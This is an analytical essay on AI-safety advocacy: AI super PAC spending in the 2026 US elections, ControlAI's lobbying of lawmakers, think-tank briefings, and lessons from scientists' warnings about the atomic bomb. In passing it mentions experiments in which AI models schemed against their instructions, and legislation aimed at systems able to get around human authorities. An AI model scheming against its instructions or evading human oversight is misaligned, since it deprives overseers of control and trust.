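In the United States, OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles disclosure filings, counted 648 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025. AI executives and investors put far more into the 2026 elections.

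### The AI money in the 2026 elections

Most of that money went through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

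The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit tied to Public First, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not pay for election campaigning.

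| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending and seat totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own numbers for that group's spending. A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower combined figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The higher totals may include state races, such as the one for governor of Florida.

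The networks' largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him, and he came second. Leading the Future had kept a prominent critic out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

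Elsewhere both networks did well in the primaries. By July Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries that had been decided, and Public First's only losing candidate was Bores, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Much of this record is explained by the networks choosing candidates who were already likely to win. In April Leading the Future announced support for three Republicans in districts the party already held, and Fox News reported that President Trump had endorsed two of them. A Republican with Trump's endorsement would probably have done well in a primary without the extra money.

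The November results have the same problem. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the money crypto and AI committees spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were likely to win, so its 41 winners don't show that it is good at winning elections.

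Losses are hard to interpret too. By Stan's figures, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, so the AI money may have hurt her. But Democrats also won in Texas and other places they had previously been unable to win, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes national conditions that were strongly unfavorable to Republicans. Without the money, Graham might still have lost, perhaps by more.

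Aaron Flint's defeat in Montana has at least three possible explanations, and one result can't show how much each mattered. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $590,000 supporting him. Guardrails Alliance, a committee that two Democratic operatives formed to oppose Leading the Future, spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The national swing also favoured his opponent.

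### What the winners owe

Helping a candidate win doesn't change the candidate's view of AI. The committees' advertisements often didn't mention AI to voters either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting back against Trump's movement, while another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men. A win for either is weak evidence of what voters in his district think of AI regulation.

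Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI. The network also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed the kind of state AI rules its funders oppose. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran advertisements for him. Both networks can count him as a success, so a list of winners is a poor guide to who got the policy they wanted.

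There is a stronger case that Public First changed who will be arguing about AI in Congress. The winning candidates it backed include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who were the architects of major AI laws in their states. Both already supported regulating AI. The results don't show that Public First's money decided either race, but if it did, it gave a committed ally a vote and a staff, which no briefing could do.

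Election money may have effects that never appear in election results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety. If 50 legislators saw what happened to Bores and dropped their bills, Leading the Future would gain more than it could from winning any single seat. A researcher could test this by comparing how the rate of introducing AI bills changed after June 2026 among legislators with difficult primaries and among colleagues with easier ones.

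There are signs of a backlash. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's involvement, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a syndicated report on NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending.

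The donor experiment with congressional offices suggests that money may still buy a hearing from the winners, and a hearing is most useful to whoever wants to block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The same rule would apply to the law Leading the Future wants, which would override the states' AI rules, so Public First would need only 41 senators to stop it.

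## Briefing lawmakers on AI risk

ControlAI emailed politicians it had never met. It started in Britain in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, and by March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. García Martínez explains how the meetings work in two accounts of the British campaign. ControlAI's figures give some idea of what the meetings achieve, but they should be read carefully.

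### From the first email to the signature

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who already took an interest in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When an MP doesn't answer, she keeps writing, because she assumes they have a full inbox rather than an objection. She reports that nobody has been angry with her for following up. Most MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Few offices therefore have anyone who could read up on AI before she arrives.

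García Martínez prepares by looking up what the parliamentarian has said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates. Two people from ControlAI usually attend. They have about 45 minutes, but they try not to hurry. Once, a colleague accepted an MP's offer of coffee despite a very long queue, and she spent the wait worrying about the time. He told her afterwards that visitors who only have time for their own talking points seem to be selling something.

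García Martínez then lists people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, because she lacks the authority to make the claim herself. She tells the parliamentarian that she too was surprised to see who had signed, and that she asked herself what was worrying them. From there she explains how engineers train AI systems and why they can't fully predict what the systems will do. She also recommends citing officials. Peter Kyle said in 2025, as Britain's technology secretary, that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and a Labour MP may find him harder to dismiss than a Canadian computer scientist.

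She answers the charge of hype by pointing to people with less to gain than the chief executives, but she also makes arguments that don't depend on anybody's reputation. She describes experiments in which AI models schemed against their instructions, and points out that engineers must show a bridge or an aircraft is safe before the public can use it.

The objections she hears are often about institutions rather than technology. One parliamentarian told her that if a product posed an unacceptable risk, the company's board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for". Others think a government that can't get videos of suicides off the internet has no hope of controlling AI. She answers that this is a good reason to act before the technology is released.

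Finally, she asks the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's statement and name a colleague who might be interested. Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but they were wrong. Another parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through to complain that he could go home "very aware and still not know what to do", so she now explains sooner what lawmakers can do.

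By the time lawmakers sign, they have heard about the laureates, the experiments, the bridges and probably an opinion poll, so it's impossible to tell from a signature which of these persuaded them. To measure what the list of names adds, ControlAI would have to leave it out of some briefings.

### What ControlAI has counted

ControlAI's published figures overlap, and some cover Britain alone while others cover every country where it works.

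| Period | Place | Who received briefings | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | UK | More than 70 parliamentarians | 1 in 3 signed | García Martínez |
| December 2024 to January 2026 | All countries | More than 200 parliamentarians | More than 110 UK supporters, with about 1 in 2 of those briefed in the UK signing | Andrea |
| To 5 May 2026 | UK | More than 160 meetings | 125 supporters, 48.5% signing after a meeting | lgonza |
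| About nine months to May 2026 | US | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | None given | lgonza |
| About nine months to May 2026 | Canada | 100 lawmakers | Several hearings and a campaign for a ban | lgonza |

ControlAI later said that it had briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. Most were presumably staff, since lgonza counted only 18 members. ControlAI has also helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials. In Canada, where one employee did all the briefings, its supporters include senators and MPs from several parties. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists one Bloc Québécois MP as signing on behalf of all his party's MPs.

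Of the 125 supporters in Britain, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and can't vote on a bill at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the House of Commons. Some of the supporters are influential on the subject. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among those in the Lords.

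The total then seems to have grown slowly. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put it at "more than 125". Rounding may hide some growth, and by then ControlAI was asking lawmakers for a ban on superintelligence, which was a stronger request.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight earlier British ones and places it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 in sixteen months works out at 94 a year. Counting only MPs, however, both campaigns gained about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 MPs in about twelve months. ControlAI had a much stranger subject to explain and only about three people explaining it, so keeping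 pace with Zero Hour is still impressive. But the claim that it was exceptionally fast depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures.

### What the signing rate can show

ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so outsiders can check the signatures, but not how many people it briefed or how it calculated the rate. lgonza declared a conflict of interest, so that assessment isn't independent either.

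The share of people who sign has risen since the campaign began. If a third of the first 70 people signed (about 23) and 48.5% of the first 160 did (about 78), then about 55 of the later 90 signed, or roughly 60%. This figure is approximate because the two counts don't cover exactly the same meetings and some of the early contacts may have signed later. García Martínez may have become better at briefing lawmakers, which she compares to tennis, a game nobody learns from books.

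Her own account suggests other reasons. She found the first ten supporters the hardest to get, because signing felt risky to them. The next 30 or 40 came at a steady pace, and after that existing supporters began to introduce their colleagues. Lawmakers who come through a friend on the list are likely to be more sympathetic than those who answer a cold email. Seeing 100 colleagues on the list also assures them that signing is safe, but they learn little from it about whether the risk is real, because most of those colleagues know no more about AI than they do.

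A surprising number of people also seem to have signed without a briefing. lgonza's rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting had properly begun. If about 78 supporters signed after a briefing, about 47 signed without one. lgonza attributes only five to ten of these to emails from constituents. Some of those who were briefed would presumably also have signed if ControlAI had just sent them the statement.

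Some lawmakers were interested in the subject long before ControlAI existed. One speaker in the House of Lords debate of 8 January 2026, one of two that ControlAI lists among its results, recalled first raising it as a hereditary peer in their twenties, after reading *The Silicon Idol*. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, describes this as a lifelong interest. ControlAI may have helped bring about the debate, but it can hardly have created that peer's concern.

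The signing rate also needs a baseline like the one in the staffer experiment, where legislators cosponsored some bills without any briefing. Nobody knows what share of the people who agreed to meet ControlAI would have signed anyway. The briefings are very effective if that share is 10%, but they add little if it is 40%.

### Whether a British law has followed

When the call for binding regulation passed 100 supporters in December 2025, the government responded that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

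In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of the signatories, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it. In September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines the forbidden systems as those able to damage national security by disabling or getting around human authorities.

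ControlAI drafted the bill for Sobel. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it. This looks like the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, since a backbencher with a few caseworkers could not easily have produced such a bill. The briefings may have mattered most because they led ControlAI to Sobel, even if they changed few other minds.

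The bill has little chance of becoming law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without government backing, very rarely pass. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often use them to raise awareness. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The letter had fewer signatories than the milder statement, which had 93 supporters in Westminster, as one would expect when a campaign asks for more.

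No government bill has followed either. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access AI models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development, so the regulation that 125 parliamentarians had asked for did not yet exist.

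The prime minister has nevertheless changed his tone. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control. Much of this resembles what ControlAI's supporters had been saying for a year.

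But two other causes fit the timing better. Officials at the government's AI Security Institute had just sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks. A cyberattack had also crippled the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham didn't take over until July.

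Events may also explain the most prominent American bills. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had been involved in an unprecedented cyber incident, as Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. Lieu was already worried, however, and by lgonza's account he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

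### Washington and Paris

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried direct persuasion in Washington before ControlAI did. Its director argued that even excellent proposals fail unless somebody explains them to politicians in person, because congressional staff have no time to find them. In his example, a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if 25 groups have AI proposals, each proposal gets one hour a year. Allowing for interruptions, he estimated the actual time at 20 to 30 minutes. By that estimate, a 45-minute briefing gives a proposal more time than most get in a year.

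In his account, quoted by García Martínez, at least five congressional offices were very surprised in December 2024 to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for something to explain what a data centre was. These offices clearly had something to learn, but it is harder to say whether they acted on what they were told. CAIP had little time to find out because it lost its funding in 2025.

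This is not evidence that briefings don't work, since donors can abandon an effective group, or keep funding an ineffective one, if they have no good way to tell them apart. CAIP's director complained that, by his own estimate, American AI governance had more than three researchers for every advocate. A researcher can show a donor a published paper, while an advocate who has spent the year changing minds in private may have nothing comparable.

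CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, briefs officials in France and at international institutions. Its head is much more pessimistic than ControlAI about what one meeting can do. He cites an experiment in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps moved their attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, although this is one of the most effective methods of persuasion that researchers have tested. He expects almost nothing from half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities. He argues that officials take a problem seriously when they hear about it repeatedly from independent sources. He wants donors to stop refusing to fund a group because another group has already "covered" the same institution, which in his experience can mean that someone gave a talk there in 2023.

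He has an interest in this conclusion, since if repetition works, donors should fund more groups like his, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason. The comparison with voters may also be too pessimistic. Voters have usually had years to form opinions on the subjects canvassers ask about, whereas most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met had hardly thought about superintelligence.

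Her record conflicts with his theory less than it first appears to. Of the 150 or so meetings she had held by February 2026, 140 were introductory, so most of her signatures must have followed a single briefing. But his theory is about what officials believe and prioritize, and signing a statement requires much less than that. Her supporters also heard the message again from constituents' emails, newspaper articles and colleagues.

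Goldman's point about independent agreement supports him, but AI-risk groups may struggle to provide independent experts. Many of their experts know each other and have read the same books, so a minister who meets three of them may hear the same argument from each.

CeSIA's head also describes a conflict between gaining access to officials and telling them about the risks. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They hoped it would help them gain access, and feared that officials who disagreed about a particular danger would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. The cautious groups could well be right about access, but a submission that names no specific risk can't persuade officials that a particular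 risk is real.

Famous companies have both helped and hindered him. After Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, French officials became more interested in cyberattacks, but not in loss of control, and some asked him whether it was all hype. He had to concede that Anthropic is good at marketing before he could persuade them that the trend was real. Officials seem to have needed a less famous visitor with fewer conflicts of interest to support a warning from a company with something to sell.

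He argues that an alarming event changes policy only if officials already understand what it means, so advocates cannot simply wait for a disaster. If so, briefings would have a delayed effect that counting signatures could not detect. A researcher could in principle test this by comparing what MPs said in Parliament after the OpenAI incident of July 2026, according to whether they had already met ControlAI, and adjusting for how much each had talked about AI before the meeting. If briefings prepare MPs for such events, the gap between the two groups should have widened that summer.

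### Paying for staff inside government

Another approach is to place people in policy jobs instead of arranging meetings with lawmakers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit founded in 2022, recruits and trains people who know about AI and other new technologies, then pays for them to spend a year or more working in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Coefficient Giving was a major early funder.

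Unlike a visiting campaigner, a fellow works in the building every day, so she can answer questions as they come up. Her boss also chose her and can ask her about anything. The caucus staffer in the veterans experiment had a similar position, and his briefings probably worked better than the advocate's.

In October 2023 the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported that this billionaire-backed network was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington, some of them in offices working on AI legislation. The critics in his report mainly feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that this shift would suit the leading AI companies. They also pointed to ties between the funder and those companies.

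Horizon and its funder replied that the programme has no policy agenda and that fellows answer to the offices that host them. The arrangement also has a long precedent, as scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. These points are a reasonable defence against the charge that donors dictate what fellows write, but they do less to address the concern that a donor who pays for experts on one subject makes that subject more prominent, even if every expert is honest. An office that receives a free AI specialist will probably do more about AI and may do less about something else.

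The criticism could also undermine the trust that the method depends on. If legislators see fellows as a billionaire's representatives, they will discount what the fellows tell them and may begin to doubt other experts with the same funding. Disclosing the funding from the start is the best protection, because a legislator who already knows who pays her adviser is less likely to feel deceived later.

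The number of placements doesn't show whether fellows change policy, because offices that ask for an AI specialist already care about AI, just as lawmakers who accept a briefing do. But Horizon could provide a better comparison than ControlAI can. If more offices want fellows than Horizon can supply, researchers could check whether the offices that don't get one introduce fewer or worse AI bills than those that do.

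### How officials' views moved without briefings

Officials have also changed their minds without visits from a campaign. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and again a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Each survey asked about 500 officials whether the government should regulate AI.

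| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

AI-risk groups had very likely briefed no more than a handful of these people. ControlAI did not begin its campaign until late 2024, and it concentrated on national politicians. The increase of 18 points in a year shows how far opinion can move without lobbying, so a campaign that runs through such a period can't take credit for every new supporter.

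Hatz and colleagues questioned different people each year, so they can't say how many individuals changed their minds. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, which should have reduced support for regulation, so the party mix doesn't explain the increase. ChatGPT is the obvious cause, but the 2023 extinction statement also came out while the second survey was under way, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

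The officials seem to have become keener on regulation in general without changing their views on much else. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in their expectations about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance or the risk of war, or in their support for any particular policy. Each official answered only some of these questions, which made small changes hard to detect. The surveys didn't ask about extinction or loss of control, so the new supporters of regulation may have been thinking of other issues, such as privacy. More than half of the officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI, which suggests many would have welcomed a briefing.

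In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA estimated that 40 sitting members of Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023. He thought only about three had pushed for serious measures. He also said the number discussing these subjects was doubling every five and a half months, which can't be true of the whole period. If the handful was five members, reaching 40 took three doublings, or about one a year, and the faster rate would have produced several hundred. That rate may describe only the most recent months.

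Some of the 40 may have brought up the risk to dismiss it. Still, the count gives a rough upper limit on what ControlAI's meetings with members could have achieved. ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress by May 2026, so at least 22 of the 40 brought up the risk without meeting ControlAI, although their staff may have met with it or another group may have told them about the risk.

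## Scientists who warned governments about the atomic bomb

It is too early to know what ControlAI's campaign will achieve, but people who worry about AI have also studied older warnings whose outcomes are known. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Grace questioned the nuclear weapons historian on MIRI's behalf about physicists who had tried to prepare for the atomic bomb. Those physicists reached Roosevelt, Churchill and a future American secretary of state.

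### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought since 1933 that one splitting atom might set off others in a chain reaction. In March 1939 he and a colleague at Columbia University found that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which made such a reaction look possible. He feared that Germany would use the reaction to make a bomb.

Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) describes two early approaches to the US Navy. For the first, the physicists sent Enrico Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize and was doing the same experiments. Fermi told a Navy committee about uranium with his usual caution, and nothing came of it. An adviser to the Navy then telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked the same adviser for money, who replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research.

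Szilard first thought of Albert Einstein because Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians and could warn her against selling uranium to Germany. Belgium controlled rich deposits in the Congo. When Szilard and fellow physicist Eugene Wigner visited him on Long Island, Einstein had never heard of the chain reaction, but he quickly understood its implications.

A friend then sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's administration. Sachs told him not to bother with government departments and offered to personally deliver a letter from Einstein to the president. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939. According to Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein also helped to write the letter and decide how it should reach the president.

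War broke out in Europe, and Sachs didn't see Roosevelt until 11 October. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) reports that Sachs gave his own summary instead of presenting the letter. He began with power stations and medicine and finished with bombs. Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told an aide that this required action. Einstein's name probably mattered most before the meeting, because it gave Sachs something worth taking to the White House.

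Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met on 21 October. The physicists had planned to ask only for the government's endorsement, to help them raise money from foundations. When an Army colonel asked how much they needed, Szilard said $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The colonel lectured them on how morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner politely replied that in that case the Army's budget should get a second look, and the colonel let them have the $2,000. In November the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020).

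The $6,000 became available only in the spring of 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and that spring. Einstein wrote again in March, warning that Szilard would publish his method unless somebody delayed the paper. Sachs passed the warning on to Roosevelt, which led to another meeting. The committee's chairman at first didn't want to invite Szilard or Fermi because the subject was secret.

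Einstein's name had won Szilard a hearing, but officials still did not trust him. In June the chairman disbanded a group of technical advisers that included Szilard and Fermi. He feared a congressional investigation if recent immigrants recommended spending half a million dollars and the work then failed. That August an Army intelligence officer advised against employing either man on secret work. In his report, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and described Szilard as very pro-German, though Szilard was a Jewish refugee who lived in terror of the Germans.

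### The British report

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, might be enough for a bomb. Szilard had told Roosevelt that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane and have to arrive by ship. In Scientific American's *The First Nuclear Arms Race*, the historian Graham Farmelo describes the Birmingham work as the first really clear picture of how a bomb could happen. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens, so they had even less official standing than Szilard.

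A British government committee, known as MAUD, took up their work and concluded in 1941 that a bomb was much easier to build than the Americans thought. The American uranium committee had decided that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to come soon. Britain sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood. He convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and Bush and his colleagues took the work away from the committee and sped it up. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without this push. He doubts the outcome would have been very different if Einstein had never written to Roosevelt.

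The museum disagrees and calls the letter vital. One argument for this view is that the committee's money paid for Fermi's measurements of graphite, which later work on reactors could use. Wellerstein points out, however, that Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and that something like the committee might have formed anyway. Two participants also support Wellerstein on the British role. Szilard writes that the American projects had low priority until the British called a bomb practical. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, said in a lecture published by The New York Review of Books that British conviction had turned a series of American committees into a major enterprise. The British had also done their own calculations, and independent agreement of this kind ought to carry the most weight.

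Einstein's fame has probably made the letter seem more important than it was. The government included the letter with many early copies of its official history of the bomb. Wellerstein sees this as the government justifying itself, since few people would object to a bomb that a famous pacifist had thought necessary.

Einstein came to regret his part in the development of the atomic bomb. He said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, although The JC's *On this day the Einstein Szilard letter* quotes him as finding "some justification" in the danger from Germany. After he warned Roosevelt about the bomb, Roosevelt took the first steps towards building one, much as Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence later helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

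### Bohr's meetings in 1944

Niels Bohr had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of the atom, and he advised the bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark. By 1944 he worried more about what would follow the bomb than about whether it would work. In an open letter reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he explains that he wanted the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, to consult early about their future security. He thought the shared danger gave them an unusual chance to build trust. Such consultation would have required Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet government about a project they were hiding from it.

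Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and on 16 May gave him half the promised hour, according to johnw in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*. Churchill made it clear that he had no interest in approaching the Soviets. Farmelo records Bohr saying afterwards, "He scolded us like two schoolboys." Churchill didn't need a physicist to explain the science. He had written about the future of nuclear energy in 1931 and chaired a talk on the newly discovered neutron in 1933, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*. The speaker was his friend Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, who was still advising him in 1944.

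Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. Bohr and Roosevelt talked for an hour and a half on 26 August 1944, and Bohr's son Aage, who was there, thought Roosevelt seemed taken with the ideas. About three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short agreement, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb and planned to keep developing it together after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

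A few days later Roosevelt questioned Bush and Cherwell about Bohr. Bush (1944) notes in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president was very much disturbed about security. He wanted to know whether people trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had found out about the project. Both advisers vouched for Bohr's importance as a physicist, and Bush described the care the Americans had taken to ensure his discretion. Frankfurter had got Bohr the meeting, but going through a man who was not supposed to know the secret had made Bohr look indiscreet.

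Bush had also misunderstood the proposal. He thought Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and then have Britain and America keep the peace with it, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr intended. Bohr or his intermediaries had evidently not explained the proposal clearly, even to a man who might have helped. Bush worried that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he didn't tell the president because Cherwell was in the room.

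Still, a clearer explanation would probably not have won Churchill over. He wanted to keep the bomb in British and American hands, and Bohr was asking him to give up the secrecy that this required. As a physicist, Bohr could say with authority that other countries would be able to build bombs, but whether Stalin would respond to openness was a question about Soviet politics, and Churchill thought himself the better judge of that.

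Historians disagree about whether Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt achieved anything. Farmelo calls it fruitless too, whereas Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, credits Bohr with some success. Roosevelt may have agreed with Bohr in August and given way to Churchill in September, or he may never have agreed and simply been charming. Either way, Aage Bohr's favourable impression of him was a poor guide to what he later signed.

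### Szilard and Byrnes

By spring 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard no longer saw a purpose for the bomb. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, warning that using the bomb could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. He thought that within six years a single sudden attack might destroy most major American cities. Einstein gave him another letter of introduction, although secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him what his concerns were. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but the president died on 12 April.

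Szilard knew many people who could reach Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Harry Truman. He reasoned that the atomic bomb project was so large that it must employ someone from Kansas City, near Truman's home, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary read the memorandum and sent Szilard to James Byrnes in South Carolina. Szilard took two colleagues, including Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. They didn't know that Byrnes was about to become secretary of state.

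Byrnes read the memorandum and answered most of its points. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had told him that Russia had no uranium. Szilard replied that such a large country must have low-grade ore, which would be good enough. Byrnes then said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars, a point Szilard later conceded. Byrnes also thought that a show of American power might make the Soviets more manageable in eastern Europe, and reminded Szilard that he came from Hungary.

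Szilard had come to warn Byrnes that a display of the bomb would provoke the Soviets, and was "completely flabbergasted" that Byrnes wanted them to see it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Byrnes as saying that the bomb might let America "dictate our own terms at the end of the war". Better evidence of its destructiveness would only have made the bomb more attractive to him.

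Szilard's personality may also have hurt him. Physics Today (1987) calls his manner provoking and reports that Groves once wanted to imprison him as a security risk. The account of the conversation is Szilard's own, from tapes he made in about 1960.

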